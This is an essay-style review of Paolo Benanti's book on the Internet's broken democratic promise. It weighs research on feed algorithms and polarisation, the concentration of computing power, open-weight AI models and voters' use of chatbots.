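# Paolo Benanti's "Il crollo di Babele" and the end of the Internet dream

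## The book and its history of the Internet's promise

*Il crollo di Babele. Che fare dopo la fine del sogno di Internet?* ("The collapse of Babel. What is to be done after the end of the Internet dream?") is a book about the Internet and democracy by Paolo Benanti, an Italian Franciscan friar and moral theologian. San Paolo, a Catholic publisher, released it on 21 November 2024. Benanti argues that the Internet promised a freer and more united world, that the companies that came to dominate it broke the promise, and that artificial intelligence (AI) is now concentrating computing power in a few hands again. His central image is the Tower of Babel, the biblical story of a people with one language who start building a great tower and end up scattered.

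Benanti works on the ethics of technology. He lectured at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome from 2008 to 2025 and is now an associate professor at Luiss, also in Rome, according to the Berkley Center's profile, *Paolo Benanti*. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General appointed him to an advisory body on AI. The RenAIssance Foundation (2023), whose scientific director he was at the time, announced the appointment and described him as one of the main inspirations for the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a Vatican-backed statement of principles. He became chairman of the Italian government's commission on AI and information on 5 January 2024, as the Pontifical Gregorian University (2024) reported. He advised Pope Francis on AI, and the Austrian Catholic news agency Kathpress, in *KI-Berater des Papstes* (2026), describes him as Pope Leo XIV's adviser too. Through these posts he has met the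 heads of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Palantir, as Gaggi (2026) notes in *Non si vede ma è ovunque*, so he has had more direct contact with the powerful companies he writes about than most of their critics have.

The Italian edition has 318 pages. In 2025 the Madrid publisher Encuentro released a 294-page Spanish edition, *El colapso de Babel*, whose subtitle mentions the end of the dream but omits the question of what to do about it. On the day the Italian edition came out, the Catholic daily *Avvenire* printed a passage from the book's conclusions (the extract), which the Brazilian institute IHU then published in Portuguese. The extract gives Benanti's own argument. The introduction by *Avvenire*'s editors and San Paolo's summary for booksellers differ on some points from the extract and from each other.

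The Internet dream is the early hope that a shared network would spread knowledge, connect people as equals and strengthen democracy. Digital Babel is Benanti's image for the global network that people built in the 2000s and that, he says, collapsed in the 2010s. A platform is a company-run service, such as Facebook, YouTube or X (formerly Twitter), that hosts what users post and selects what others see.

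### Where the dream came from

The dream had a technical basis. A newspaper or television station lets a few people address many, but on the Internet any connected machine can send data to any other. Someone with no press or broadcasting licence could in principle reach the whole world, and a censor would have far more channels to watch. In its summary of *Il crollo di Babele*, San Paolo describes a promise that went well beyond publishing, in which the network would change how people communicate, inform themselves, decide, invest and govern. The step from easier communication to better democracy also assumes that people will use the network to talk to those who differ from them, that accurate information will travel about as well as falsehood, and that no new gatekeeper will replace the old ones.

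In the extract, Benanti (2024) traces the Internet dream mainly to the Californian counterculture of the 1960s. The "flower children" lived by a communal ideal, wanted to widen their horizons and despised centralised authority. In his view, these attitudes were the philosophical and ethical foundations of the Internet and the personal computer. He calls the heirs of this culture the "Bit generation", a pun on the Beat generation, and places their centre in Silicon Valley, between San Francisco and San Jose.

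Alongside the counterculture, Benanti describes a "colder" strand, the nerds, centred in Seattle, the home of Bill Gates's Microsoft. Gates and those like him believed above all that technology was central to the future of society and a direct means to personal success and power. An earlier version of the passage, which Benanti (2024) published in *Avvenire* that July, includes the counterculture but not Seattle. Adding Gates makes the wish for power part of the Internet's origins, whereas the earlier version made the later rise of the platforms look like a betrayal from outside. The geography fits this account less well, because Google, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which went on to earn their money from users' attention and data, all grew up around San Francisco, not Seattle.

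Neither strand built the network. The Internet descends from the ARPANET, which the US Defense Department's research agency financed. The ARPANET linked its first computers, at two Californian research centres, in 1969. Engineers working under the same agency designed the common rules that let separate networks exchange data. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web, the system of linked pages that most people mean by "the Internet", at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, and in 1993 CERN made the technology free for anyone to use. Much of the openness that Benanti credits to the flower children therefore also has a practical explanation, which is that publicly funded researchers needed different kinds of computers to exchange data and had no product to sell.

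Benanti mentions that the first computers served the Second World War, but in the extract he leaves out the military when he turns to the network's ideals. Other writers object to this kind of omission. In an interview with the Italian magazine Doppiozero, a critic of the technology companies argues that Silicon Valley prefers tales of geniuses in garages and leaves out the Cold War, although Apple, by this critic's account, benefited for decades from military research money that went to Stanford. Yasha Levine wrote a book on the subject, *Surveillance Valley* (2018), which Loeb reviewed in *All Watched Over By Machines*. Loeb also has little patience with the industry's idealism, and compares Google's old motto "don't be evil" to a steam vent that lets pressure out before anything explodes.

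Military funding is compatible with a countercultural ethos, since people can hold ideals that their funders do not share. John Perry Barlow is the best example in support of Benanti's genealogy. Barlow wrote lyrics for the Grateful Dead, the San Francisco rock band, and in February 1996 he published "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace" in protest against a new American telecommunications law. He told governments that they had no authority over the network and promised a world that anyone could enter without privilege or prejudice. He saw the state as his adversary and objected to companies mainly when they lobbied for laws. He offered no defence against a private firm that might one day decide what everyone sees. His hope was not new, and the interviewer in Doppiozero likens it to that of the people who had once expected cable television to set its viewers free.

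### The tower in Genesis and in Benanti

In chapter 11 of Genesis, the whole earth speaks one language. A people settles on a plain in Shinar, in Mesopotamia, and learns to bake bricks. They set out to build a city and a tower with its top in the heavens, because they want to make a name for themselves and avoid being scattered. God comes down and observes that they will now be able to do anything they plan. He confuses their speech and scatters them over the earth, and they stop building. The narrator links the city's name, Babel, to a Hebrew verb meaning "to confuse".

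In this story, the builders abandon the unfinished city, but the tower does not fall. Later retellings, such as the ancient Jewish Book of Jubilees, have a wind throw it down, and Benanti's title follows that version. In the extract, he mentions Babel only in the last sentence, where he writes that what people do in the 2030s will be their legacy after the fall of the digital Babel. *Avvenire*'s editors give a fuller parallel, which they attribute to the book, with society as the builder and the Internet and the smartphone as its materials.

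San Paolo's summary reverses the moral of the Babel story. It describes the tower as a united world in which everyone speaks the same language and feels they are equal citizens, and it treats the coming "dispersion of languages and experiences" as a crisis. The publisher writes that people can no longer be present online with their bodies and voices, no longer know who they are or what they think, and can trust nothing. The summary presents the common language as a good that humanity is losing, whereas in Genesis it makes the overreach possible and God puts an end to it. A columnist in the Catalan newspaper Ara (2026), drawing on an essay by the writer Joan-Lluís Lluís, defends the biblical view, arguing that a single language means a single story and a single authority, that the tower was an imperial project, and that the variety of languages is a gift.

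If the tower was a good thing, the task after its fall is to repair it, but if it was overreach, then one worldwide network under a handful of owners was itself the mistake, and dispersal might bring some relief. Benanti's politics fit the second reading better, because he fears the concentration of power most. San Paolo leans that way too in its final line, which anticipates a world still connected but perhaps less dependent. The parallel also fails on the cause of the collapse, because God stops the builders of Genesis from outside, while in Benanti's history the damage comes from the platform companies, who were among the builders.

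Even the date of the collapse is uncertain. San Paolo writes that the tower "is about to collapse", *Avvenire*'s editors put the collapse in the 2010s, and Benanti writes in the extract as though it has already happened.

### Two decades, two symbols

In *Avvenire*'s summary of this history, society built a global tower out of the Internet and the smartphone in the first decade of the century. The tower reached its height with the Arab Spring of 2011, the wave of uprisings against authoritarian governments in North Africa and the Middle East, when many people became convinced that digital media could unite and free whole peoples. The second decade brought the large platforms and their need to earn money from users' data. The tower fell amid unrest, false news and hostility between camps. The low point was 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress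 from confirming his election defeat.

Benanti himself uses these two symbols, writing that Cairo's Tahrir Square made the global platforms look like instruments of freedom and democracy, and that the Capitol cast a sinister shadow over them. In his next book, *La nuova logica del dominio* (2026), he starts the story instead in 2002, when the world's digital storage first exceeded its analogue storage, according to Maffettone's review, *L'eterna lotta tra etica e potere*.

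Benanti gives the platforms several distinct roles in the attack on the Capitol:

- On Facebook, Twitter and YouTube people spread false claims about the presidential election, and these fed the conspiracy theories behind the assault.
- Trump used social media to speak to his followers directly, past the traditional press, and to call on them to contest the result.
- On the smaller sites Gab and Parler his supporters exchanged advice on how to avoid the police and which tools would force the Capitol's doors.
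- During the attack, live posts both documented the violence and stirred up more of it.

Benanti puts the toll at five dead, more than 140 police officers injured, over $1.5 million in damage and more than 1,200 people facing charges, though the only police officer among the dead died the next day, of strokes that Washington's medical examiner classed as natural. He also notes that the House committee of inquiry held Trump chiefly responsible, a finding slightly at odds with his own focus on the platforms.

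Research on the Arab uprisings partly supports the first symbol. In *Blogs and Bullets II* (2012), Sean Aday and colleagues tracked clicks on shortened web links shared on Twitter about the protests in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Bahrain. Most of the clicks came from outside those countries. The team concluded that the links had mainly spread information to the rest of the world, and found little sign that they had driven protest on the ground or carried it from one country to the next. Their measure misses Facebook posts, text messages and anything else people passed on without such a link. In Zeynep Tufekci and Christopher Wilson's 2012 survey of people who had taken part in the Tahrir Square demonstrations, social media users were much more likely than others to have come on the first day, when turning out was most dangerous. But many respondents had heard of the protests face to face or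 by telephone, and the crowds kept growing when the Egyptian government cut off almost all Internet access in late January 2011.

So the platforms probably helped some people to act early and certainly helped the world to watch, but that is much less than freeing a people. The Italian journalist Daniele Chieffi similarly argues in an interview with Testini, *Intervista a Daniele Chieffi*, that social networks amplified a discontent that already existed.

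The evidence on the Capitol attack differs for the different items on Benanti's list. In *Mail-In Voter Fraud* (2020), Yochai Benkler and colleagues at Harvard studied how the claim that postal voting invites fraud spread in the months before the election. They found that Trump and other political leaders drove the claim, which spread mainly through the mass media, with social media in a supporting role. This weakens the idea that Trump bypassed the traditional press. After the vote the platforms mattered more. A Facebook group under the slogan "Stop the Steal" gathered more than 300,000 members in about a day before the company removed it on 5 November 2020, and Trump used Twitter to summon his supporters to Washington for 6 January. Gab and Parler were small sites that drew users by promising not to police what they posted, so a theory about large platforms that profit from personal data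 does not explain them very well.

Two events are a thin basis for a history of two decades, and these two have little in common except the use of social media, which helped people who already shared a grievance find each other quickly and easily. The Arab protests were against dictatorships, whereas the crowd ten years later, in a different part of the world, was protesting against the result of a free election. Using these events as symbols also leaves out much of what happened in between. Miconi (2013), in *Vito Campanelli. InfoWar*, was already writing that the activist Aaron Swartz and Edward Snowden, who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, had reminded everyone that the Web guarantees neither transparency nor democracy. Testini dates the change of mood to Brexit and Trump's election in 2016. A commentary on the Vatican website emphasises Cambridge Analytica,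 the consultancy that used Facebook data to aim political messages at individual voters. Snowden's case fits Benanti's outline least, because the state was the chief offender, much as Barlow would have expected. Some people doubted the Internet's promise even when belief in it was strongest. Evgeny Morozov published *The Net Delusion*, an attack on the idea that the Internet favours democracy, in January 2011, as the Arab protests were spreading.

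The two symbols capture how educated Western opinion about the Internet moved from hope to alarm, but they don't show what caused the change. Chieffi, answering Testini, says that the technology did not change between the Arab Spring and Trump, but that people came to better understand the networks and how to exploit them. If he is right, there was no collapse, and people only noticed late what they had built. Facebook's business model supports his view, since the company was already selling advertising based on its users' data before the protests in Tahrir Square. But he overstates how little the technology changed. In 2011 Twitter showed posts in chronological order, and from 2016 it used software to choose which to show first. Benanti's account holds only if changes of that kind altered what people believed or how they felt about their opponents.

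## How platforms are said to divide the public

Benanti's explanation of the collapse starts with how platforms earn money and ends with how citizens treat one another. Written out in full, it has five steps:

1. A platform that charges its users nothing has to earn money some other way, and the usual way is advertising.
2. Advertisers pay for attention, and they pay more when data about users help them reach the right people.
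3. The platform's recommender algorithm, the software that chooses and orders the posts each user sees, therefore selects what will hold that user's attention.
4. Users see more and more of what they already think.
5. People who disagree talk to each other less and have fewer facts in common.

The extract covers only the end of this chain. Benanti writes that platforms spread disinformation, and he lists "echo chambers", closed circles in which people hear mainly their own side, among the labels that commentators give to the present age. The claim that users see more of what they already think comes from a January 2026 summary of the book's thesis in the Catholic magazine Omnes. The algorithm reinforces a person's own ideas and discards other people's, which reduces dialogue and leaves each side knowing less about what the other thinks. The claim that platforms need to make money from users'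 data comes from *Avvenire*'s editors. None of these texts mentions advertising. The commercial steps come from the standard account of the platforms' business, and Benanti's argument needs them to connect the companies' profits to their users' opinions.

### The business of attention

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, earns nearly all its revenue from advertising. Each extra minute a user spends on the service lets Meta show more advertisements, and a record of what the user reads and buys lets it charge more for each one. The recommender algorithm uses the same record. It estimates how likely the user is to click, comment on or keep watching each available post, combines these estimates into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts first. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that platforms choose posts largely by predictions of this kind.

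Benanti has written more about the data than about the advertisements. In *Avvenire* in July 2024, he argued that the smartphone now mediates most of what people do in a day, turning ordinary acts into digital transactions and personal life into data. His 2026 book, *La nuova logica del dominio*, is darker. *Perché leggere il libro di padre Benanti*, a review on the website of the book's publisher, Laterza, describes a world in which data are the currency and platforms are invisible structures of mass control that work by persuasion and prediction.

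The weakest step in this argument is the one from attention to agreement. Software that selects posts to hold attention has no built-in preference for posts that the user agrees with. People stop to read what makes them angry as well as what flatters them, and Stray and colleagues cite several studies in which moralising posts and posts hostile to the other camp drew more engagement. So a feed could divide people by sheltering them from their opponents, as Omnes claims, or by regularly showing them hostile posts. The evidence for sheltering is much weaker than the evidence for hostility.

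### From suspicion to doubt

Benanti also thinks that algorithms have changed how people hold beliefs. He starts from the "masters of suspicion". The extract doesn't name them, but the phrase is the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur's term for Karl Marx, Friedrich Nietzsche and Sigmund Freud. Marx looked for class interest behind ideas, Nietzsche for the will to power behind morality, and Freud for unconscious wishes behind the reasons people give. In Benanti's account, they gave postmodern thinkers the tools to attack modernity's certainties, which led to pluralism, relativism and a constant questioning of absolute truths.

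Benanti says that in the 2020s society has moved from suspicion to doubt, and that people did not reach this doubt by reasoning. He attributes it to the technology of algorithms, "with which we weave society". Marx distrusted the official story because he had studied it and believed he had a better one, whereas someone scrolling through contradictory posts, some of them fabricated, can end up unsure of everything without having examined anything. Benanti adds that this doubt takes away any possible basis for a person's subjectivity, which seems to mean that people lose the standpoint from which they could judge. At least in the Portuguese translation, he denies that the doubt is existential and then calls it existential in the next sentence.

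He offers no evidence for this shift, and it fits awkwardly with the thesis about polarisation, the growing distance between political camps. People who see only opinions they already share should become more certain. Both claims can hold if people are certain of their own camp's version of events and distrust whatever newspapers, courts and election officials tell them. The crowd at the Capitol, for example, had no doubt that Trump had won. In that case people keep their convictions, but the two camps agree on fewer facts.

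### Switching the algorithm off and on

During the 2020 US election campaign, Meta let outside academics change what consenting users saw. The resulting studies, published in July 2023, examined both people's opinions on issues and affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other political camp. A common way to measure this dislike is the "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

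Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave a random group of users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, and left the others with the algorithm. About 23,000 people took part on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023). People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, so the algorithm does hold attention. They saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more from sources with politically mixed audiences. After three months, neither their opinions on issues nor their dislike of the other side had changed significantly. This was disappointing because chronological feeds were a popular proposed remedy. Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked Facebook's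 internal documents, had suggested them, according to Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies*.

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the sheltering mechanism directly, first measuring how sheltered American Facebook users were. The median user got 50.4% of posts from friends, pages and groups on the same political side and 14.7% from the opposite side. About one user in five got more than three quarters from the same side. But political posts made up only about 7% of what the median user saw.

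The team then pushed like-minded sources down the feeds of a random group among 23,377 users for three months. Such sources fell from 53.7% of what these people saw to 36.2%, while posts from the other side rose from 20.7% to only 27.9%. Users clicked on or reacted to the remaining like-minded posts at a higher rate than before. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably, including affective polarisation, extremity of opinion and belief in false claims. The researchers could rule out any effect of 0.12 standard deviations or more. (A standard deviation measures how widely people differ on a scale, and a shift of 0.12 would move an average person past about five in every hundred others.)

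Some authors worked for Meta, but the company could not block publication and the academics took no money from it. A bigger limitation is that both teams only removed something from the platforms of people who had used them for years. Nyhan and colleagues warn that adding like-minded content might polarise people more than removing it depolarises them.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 Americans to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one did not change their political views, just as on Facebook. But people who switched the other way became more engaged with X, and their views on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example,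 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, whom they began to follow and would keep following after it was turned off. A study that only switches an algorithm off would miss this effect. The evidence comes from about 1,200 people who were already using the chronological feed when the study began, and they may differ from other users in ways the team couldn't measure.

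This result only partly supports Benanti. It confirms that a platform's algorithm can change political opinions, and it supports his worry about shared facts, because posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed and posts from political activists 27% more often. But affective polarisation did not change. The conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds was also higher with the algorithm (9.3%) than without it (5.4%), so the algorithm did not simply show people what they already thought. It did favour activists' posts from the user's own side, which fits his thesis better.

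### Hostile posts

The hostility mechanism has better support. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted each feed before it reached the screen. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

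After three days of observation, the extension moved hostile posts down the feed for some people and added them for others, while comparison groups kept their usual feeds. A week later, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their comparison group, and those who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years of change at the rate American partisan hostility has been growing. Both estimates have wide margins of error, though, and the ranges nearly include zero. The team had also selected people with a fair amount of politics in their feeds, so the effect on an average user is probably smaller. People shown more hostile posts felt angrier and sadder while scrolling, and people shown fewer felt less so, but these differences had disappeared by the final survey.

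Stray and colleagues tried something similar for longer and on more platforms. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One promoted curious and compassionate posts and demoted insults and outrage, another added items from 95 credible news outlets, and the rest favoured posts that appealed across party lines or posts that contradicted political stereotypes. Together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other by about 1.5 degrees. Demoting outrage and adding news worked best. Nyhan and colleagues could not rule out an effect this small, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to. The effect might have been larger if the browser extension that changed the feeds had worked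 on phones, where most people use social media.

Participants also trusted other people in general slightly more, by 1.7 points out of 100, which is relevant to Benanti's idea that doubt is spreading. They did not become better informed, even when the researchers showed them more news.

These experiments also test the commercial half of the argument. If division keeps people on a platform, a calmer feed should drive them away. Stray and colleagues found that people with calmer feeds spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Piccardi's team found no significant change in the time people spent on X or in how often they shared posts. A platform could apparently reduce hostility a little while losing almost none of its users' time. This weakens the business model both as an excuse for the companies and as an explanation of why their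 feeds are hostile. Users did report slightly worse experiences with the calmer feeds, especially with added news and challenges to stereotypes.

### Division without an algorithm

People also sort themselves into like-minded groups. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a simulated network of 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile based on a real American survey respondent. The users could post, repost and follow one another, and they quickly formed partisan clusters. Roughly nine in ten links were between users on the same side (a score of –0.84 on an index from –1, when everyone follows only their own side, to +1, when everyone follows only the other side). A tenth of the posts received 90% of all reposts, and the more partisan users had slightly more followers.

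Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems arise without any recommender algorithm. This is not quite true of the basic version of their simulation, in which widely reposted posts from strangers made up half of each user's feed. When they showed strangers' posts in chronological order instead, attention spread much more evenly, but the partisan clusters remained and the link between extreme views and influence became stronger. The simulation tracks who follows whom, not how opinions change, so it can explain how echo chambers form but provides little evidence about whether they make anyone more extreme. Language models may also produce a caricature of partisan behaviour, and the researchers present their findings as a starting point.

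*Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which the algorithm has a larger role. In this model, users enter echo chambers sooner, and the chambers become more intense, when software recommends content than when it recommends people to follow. Clustering can happen in more than one way in both models, but they differ in how much the feed's design adds to it.

Sandra González-Bailón, a communication scholar who worked on both Facebook studies, and the journalist Jordi Pérez Colomé argue in their book *El vuelco* (2026) that small, active minorities have changed politics because they produce so much of what everyone else sees. In an interview with her university, *How Social Networks Reshaped Society and Politics*, González-Bailón calls these networked minorities the real drivers of change and rejects the idea that algorithms alone control what people see. Their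 publisher, Planeta, describes the algorithms as loudspeakers for human will. On this view, networks sometimes enclose people in bubbles, but algorithms radicalise them much less than most of us believe, and false claims spread mainly among people who already want them.

This objection to Benanti is serious if he means that algorithms created the division, but less so if he means that they made it worse, because amplification greatly helps a minority that wants to sound like a majority. The experiment on X found that activists wrote the posts and the algorithm showed them to people who had never chosen to follow those activists.

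### What short experiments miss

Benanti's best reply is that these experiments are too small and too short to test his claim about whole societies over a decade or more. Suppose ranking by engagement led politicians to attack each other and newspapers to write angrier headlines. Everyone in an experiment would be exposed to the same politicians and headlines, whichever feed they had, so comparing the groups would show no difference, however great the damage.

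Several of the researchers accept this. Nyhan and colleagues write that their design cannot capture the cumulative effects of years on Facebook. In *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025), Joe Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the groups in a feed experiment affect each other, since a user with a chronological feed still sees posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared. Stray and colleagues expect that changing the feed for everyone would have a larger effect than their experiment could measure, because journalists and politicians would adapt to what the new algorithm rewarded. Experiments in which people leave a platform come a little closer to what Benanti has in mind. In one of these, in 2018, giving up Facebook reduced political polarisation, as Gauthier and colleagues note.

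Some evidence suggests that parties have already adapted. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on an internal Facebook document from 2019 about political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that a change in Facebook's algorithm had led it to shift from an even mix of positive and negative posts to 80% negative ones. This is one party's account of itself, but an experiment on individual users would miss this kind of change.

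But if experiments on users can't count against the thesis, Benanti needs some other kind of evidence, and the long-term trends don't help him much. Americans' dislike of the other party has been growing for about four decades, since long before Facebook opened in 2004. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization* (2020), by Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, compared several rich democracies over the same period and found that hostility between parties had risen fastest in the United States but had fallen in others, including Germany and Sweden. A forty-year trend can hide a recent rise, and platforms may do more harm in a country with two large parties and fiercely partisan television than in one with many parties and strong public broadcasters. Still, Germans and Swedes use Facebook and YouTube too, and anyone who starts from the platforms' business model has to explain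 why hostility rose in the United States while it fell in those countries.

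## Computing power, generative AI and democracy

Benanti also makes an argument about computational power that does not depend on whether feeds divide people. He uses the term for both the capacity to process data and the social power that comes from controlling it. In the extract, he describes the history of computing as this power spreading from a few institutions to ordinary people, then becoming concentrated again in a few companies.

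### From the mainframe to the cloud

Benanti starts with the Second World War, when governments built the first computers for military use. From the 1950s silicon transistors made computers smaller, faster and more reliable, and in the 1960s integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip, cut their size and cost again. These computers were still mainframes, large machines named after the cabinets that held their processors and memory, and only institutions such as banks and ministries could own one. In the 1970s the microprocessor, a complete processing unit on a single chip, made the personal computer possible. Benanti says that it "democratised" computing power, and that the counterculture then drove the decentralisation of the following decades.

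In Benanti's account, the smartphone both completed this process and began to reverse it. It put a computer in people's pockets, but one that relied on a network they didn't control and mostly didn't notice. AI services take the reversal further, because much of their work happens in the cloud, in a company's data centres. He observes that phone users hardly know what runs on the device and what runs elsewhere.

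Benanti's history of the hardware is sound, but centralisation began well before AI. Search engines have always run in their owners' data centres. Webmail and social networks moved people's letters and photographs into company data centres in the 2000s, and Amazon began renting out computing by the hour in 2006. The mainframe was also less remote than Benanti implies, since by the late 1960s many people could share one from terminals in other buildings, much as they share the cloud now. The self-contained personal computer of the 1980s looks more like an exception than the natural end point of computing's development. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code on request, does add something new. A search engine returned a list of pages for the user to read and compare, whereas a chatbot does much of the reading and comparing itself.

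### A question to a phone assistant

Suppose a voter asks a phone aloud where to vote on Tuesday and what is on the ballot. Phone makers divide the work differently, but on a recent phone it goes roughly like this:

| Step | Where it usually runs | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Turning speech into text | On the phone, or in the cloud on older models | The maker of the operating system |
| Checking whether a small model on the phone can answer | On the phone | The maker of the operating system, who also sets the default assistant |
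| Carrying the question to a data centre | Mobile network and Internet | The network operators |
| Searching for current information | In the cloud | The search company, and the websites that let it read their pages |
| Composing the answer | In the cloud | The AI company, which trained the model and wrote its standing instructions |
| Showing or reading out the answer | On the phone | The maker of the operating system |

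The voter notices only the first and last steps. One company can control nearly all the steps, as Google does when someone asks its Gemini assistant a question on an Android phone. Apple announced a more mixed system in June 2024, five months before *Il crollo di Babele* came out. A small model on the iPhone handled simple requests, Apple's own servers handled harder ones, and OpenAI's ChatGPT could answer some of the rest. The iPhone needed the user's permission to send anything to ChatGPT, but not to use Apple's servers. Benanti is therefore right that most users can't tell where their requests are processed.

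Where the assistant runs affects privacy and whether it works without a signal, but it has less effect on what the voter ends up believing. Even a model that runs entirely on the phone comes from a company that chose its training data, and the phone's owner can't easily inspect it. The company has most influence over the voter when its software selects sources and words the answer, wherever that happens.

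### The oligarchy of the cloud

Benanti uses the term "computational democracy" for a democracy whose public life runs through computers and networks. He thinks computing can make citizens' part in public decisions more effective and inclusive, but he fears that such a democracy will collapse into an "oligarchy of the cloud", in which the few who own the central computers hold the power. To reach this conclusion, he has to assume that AI needs central computing, that central computing means central control, and that control of computing gives political power.

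Not all AI needs central computing. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open software, describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, because the model is small enough to fit on the phone. But recognising a leaf disease is a narrow task. Benanti's assumption holds for the strongest general models, which are far too large for any phone.

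Open-weight models largely determine whether central computing also means central control. Their developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run the models on their own machines. Open source is a stricter standard. Lambert explains in *Open Language Models* (2026) that it also requires the training data and code, which let others study or rebuild the model.

In late 2026 a few companies hold the strongest models, and open-weight models follow some months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight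 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka acknowledges that the true lag may be longer, because companies may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of the same group, finds a wider gap in computer security. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, so the longer lag is probably a better guide to how far behind open models are on unfamiliar work.

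Running a large open model is expensive. The investor Tunguz puts Kimi K3, an earlier model in Moonshot's series, at 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, about as much as ninety 16-gigabyte laptops have. A server that can hold the model and answer at a useful speed costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Publishing weights spreads power, but mainly to organisations. A hospital, a university or a ministry can run the model in its own building and keep its data there. Several companies can host the same model, so a customer who dislikes one host's prices or rules can move to another, and the developer can't take back downloaded copies. Customers of a closed model have none of these options, because they depend on its owner for every answer. Computing can therefore be centralised without having a single controller. Individuals gain less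 directly, since most of them will still send their questions to somebody else's data centre.

Open weights also leave some control with the developers, who choose the training data and can keep their next model closed. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Many hosts rent their machines from the large cloud companies, and one of those companies, Amazon, makes the leading American open model. Open weights extend control beyond the owners of the closed models, but sharing in it still takes a good deal of money.

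The lag may not matter much for Benanti's argument. A model from last spring can help voters find their polling place as well as the newest one can, if it has access to current information. The companies' influence over voters probably comes more from habit and default phone settings than from a lead of a few months.

### From computing to political power

The last assumption, that control of computing gives political power, is the hardest to test. IBM dominated the mainframe business for decades but did not govern anyone. Benanti answers this objection in his 2026 book, *La nuova logica del dominio* ("The new logic of domination"), which Gaggi reviewed in *Non si vede ma è ovunque*. He argues that IBM's machines controlled only the operations of companies and governments, while today's platforms control basic parts of the daily lives of billions of people. If he is right, the power comes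 from what the computers do, so the amount of computing in one place is a poor measure of it.

Cassese's *L'epoca degli imperi digitali* illustrates such power with the case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court. The United States sanctioned him in 2025 after the court had authorised arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Electronic payment systems, booking sites and other online services suspended or limited his accounts, and some European banks restricted their dealings with him for fear of American law. Guillou described this as a form of digital exclusion.

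The case supports Benanti's point about dependence, but the word "oligarchy" fits it less well, because the companies were carrying out a government's decision. Cassese, a jurist who cites Benanti's 2026 book on the dangers to democracy, thinks that public and private power have merged. He notes that about 70% of the business delegation that accompanied Trump to China in May 2026 came from the digital and technology sectors. He compares this merger to the British East India Company, which raised taxes and kept an army without adequate public control. Adam Smith attacked the company in *The Wealth of Nations*. The East India Company is a closer parallel than the mainframe. The comparison also means that weakening the companies would not be enough if a government could still use the same services to shut someone out.

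### Chatbots as a source of election information

Generative AI gives the owners of computing power a more direct route into politics, because people now ask chatbots about elections. In July 2026, *The Philadelphia Inquirer* described a Los Angeles voter who wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the top two places in the mayoral primary and asked Anthropic's Claude for strategic options. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city councillor (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Bass and Raman both advanced.

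She belongs to a minority. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026, before the midterm elections. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 21% had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. By the same measure, 12% turned to AI to find out how to vote, 10% to find out how to register and 10% to decide whom to vote for. The margin of error is 2.9 percentage points.

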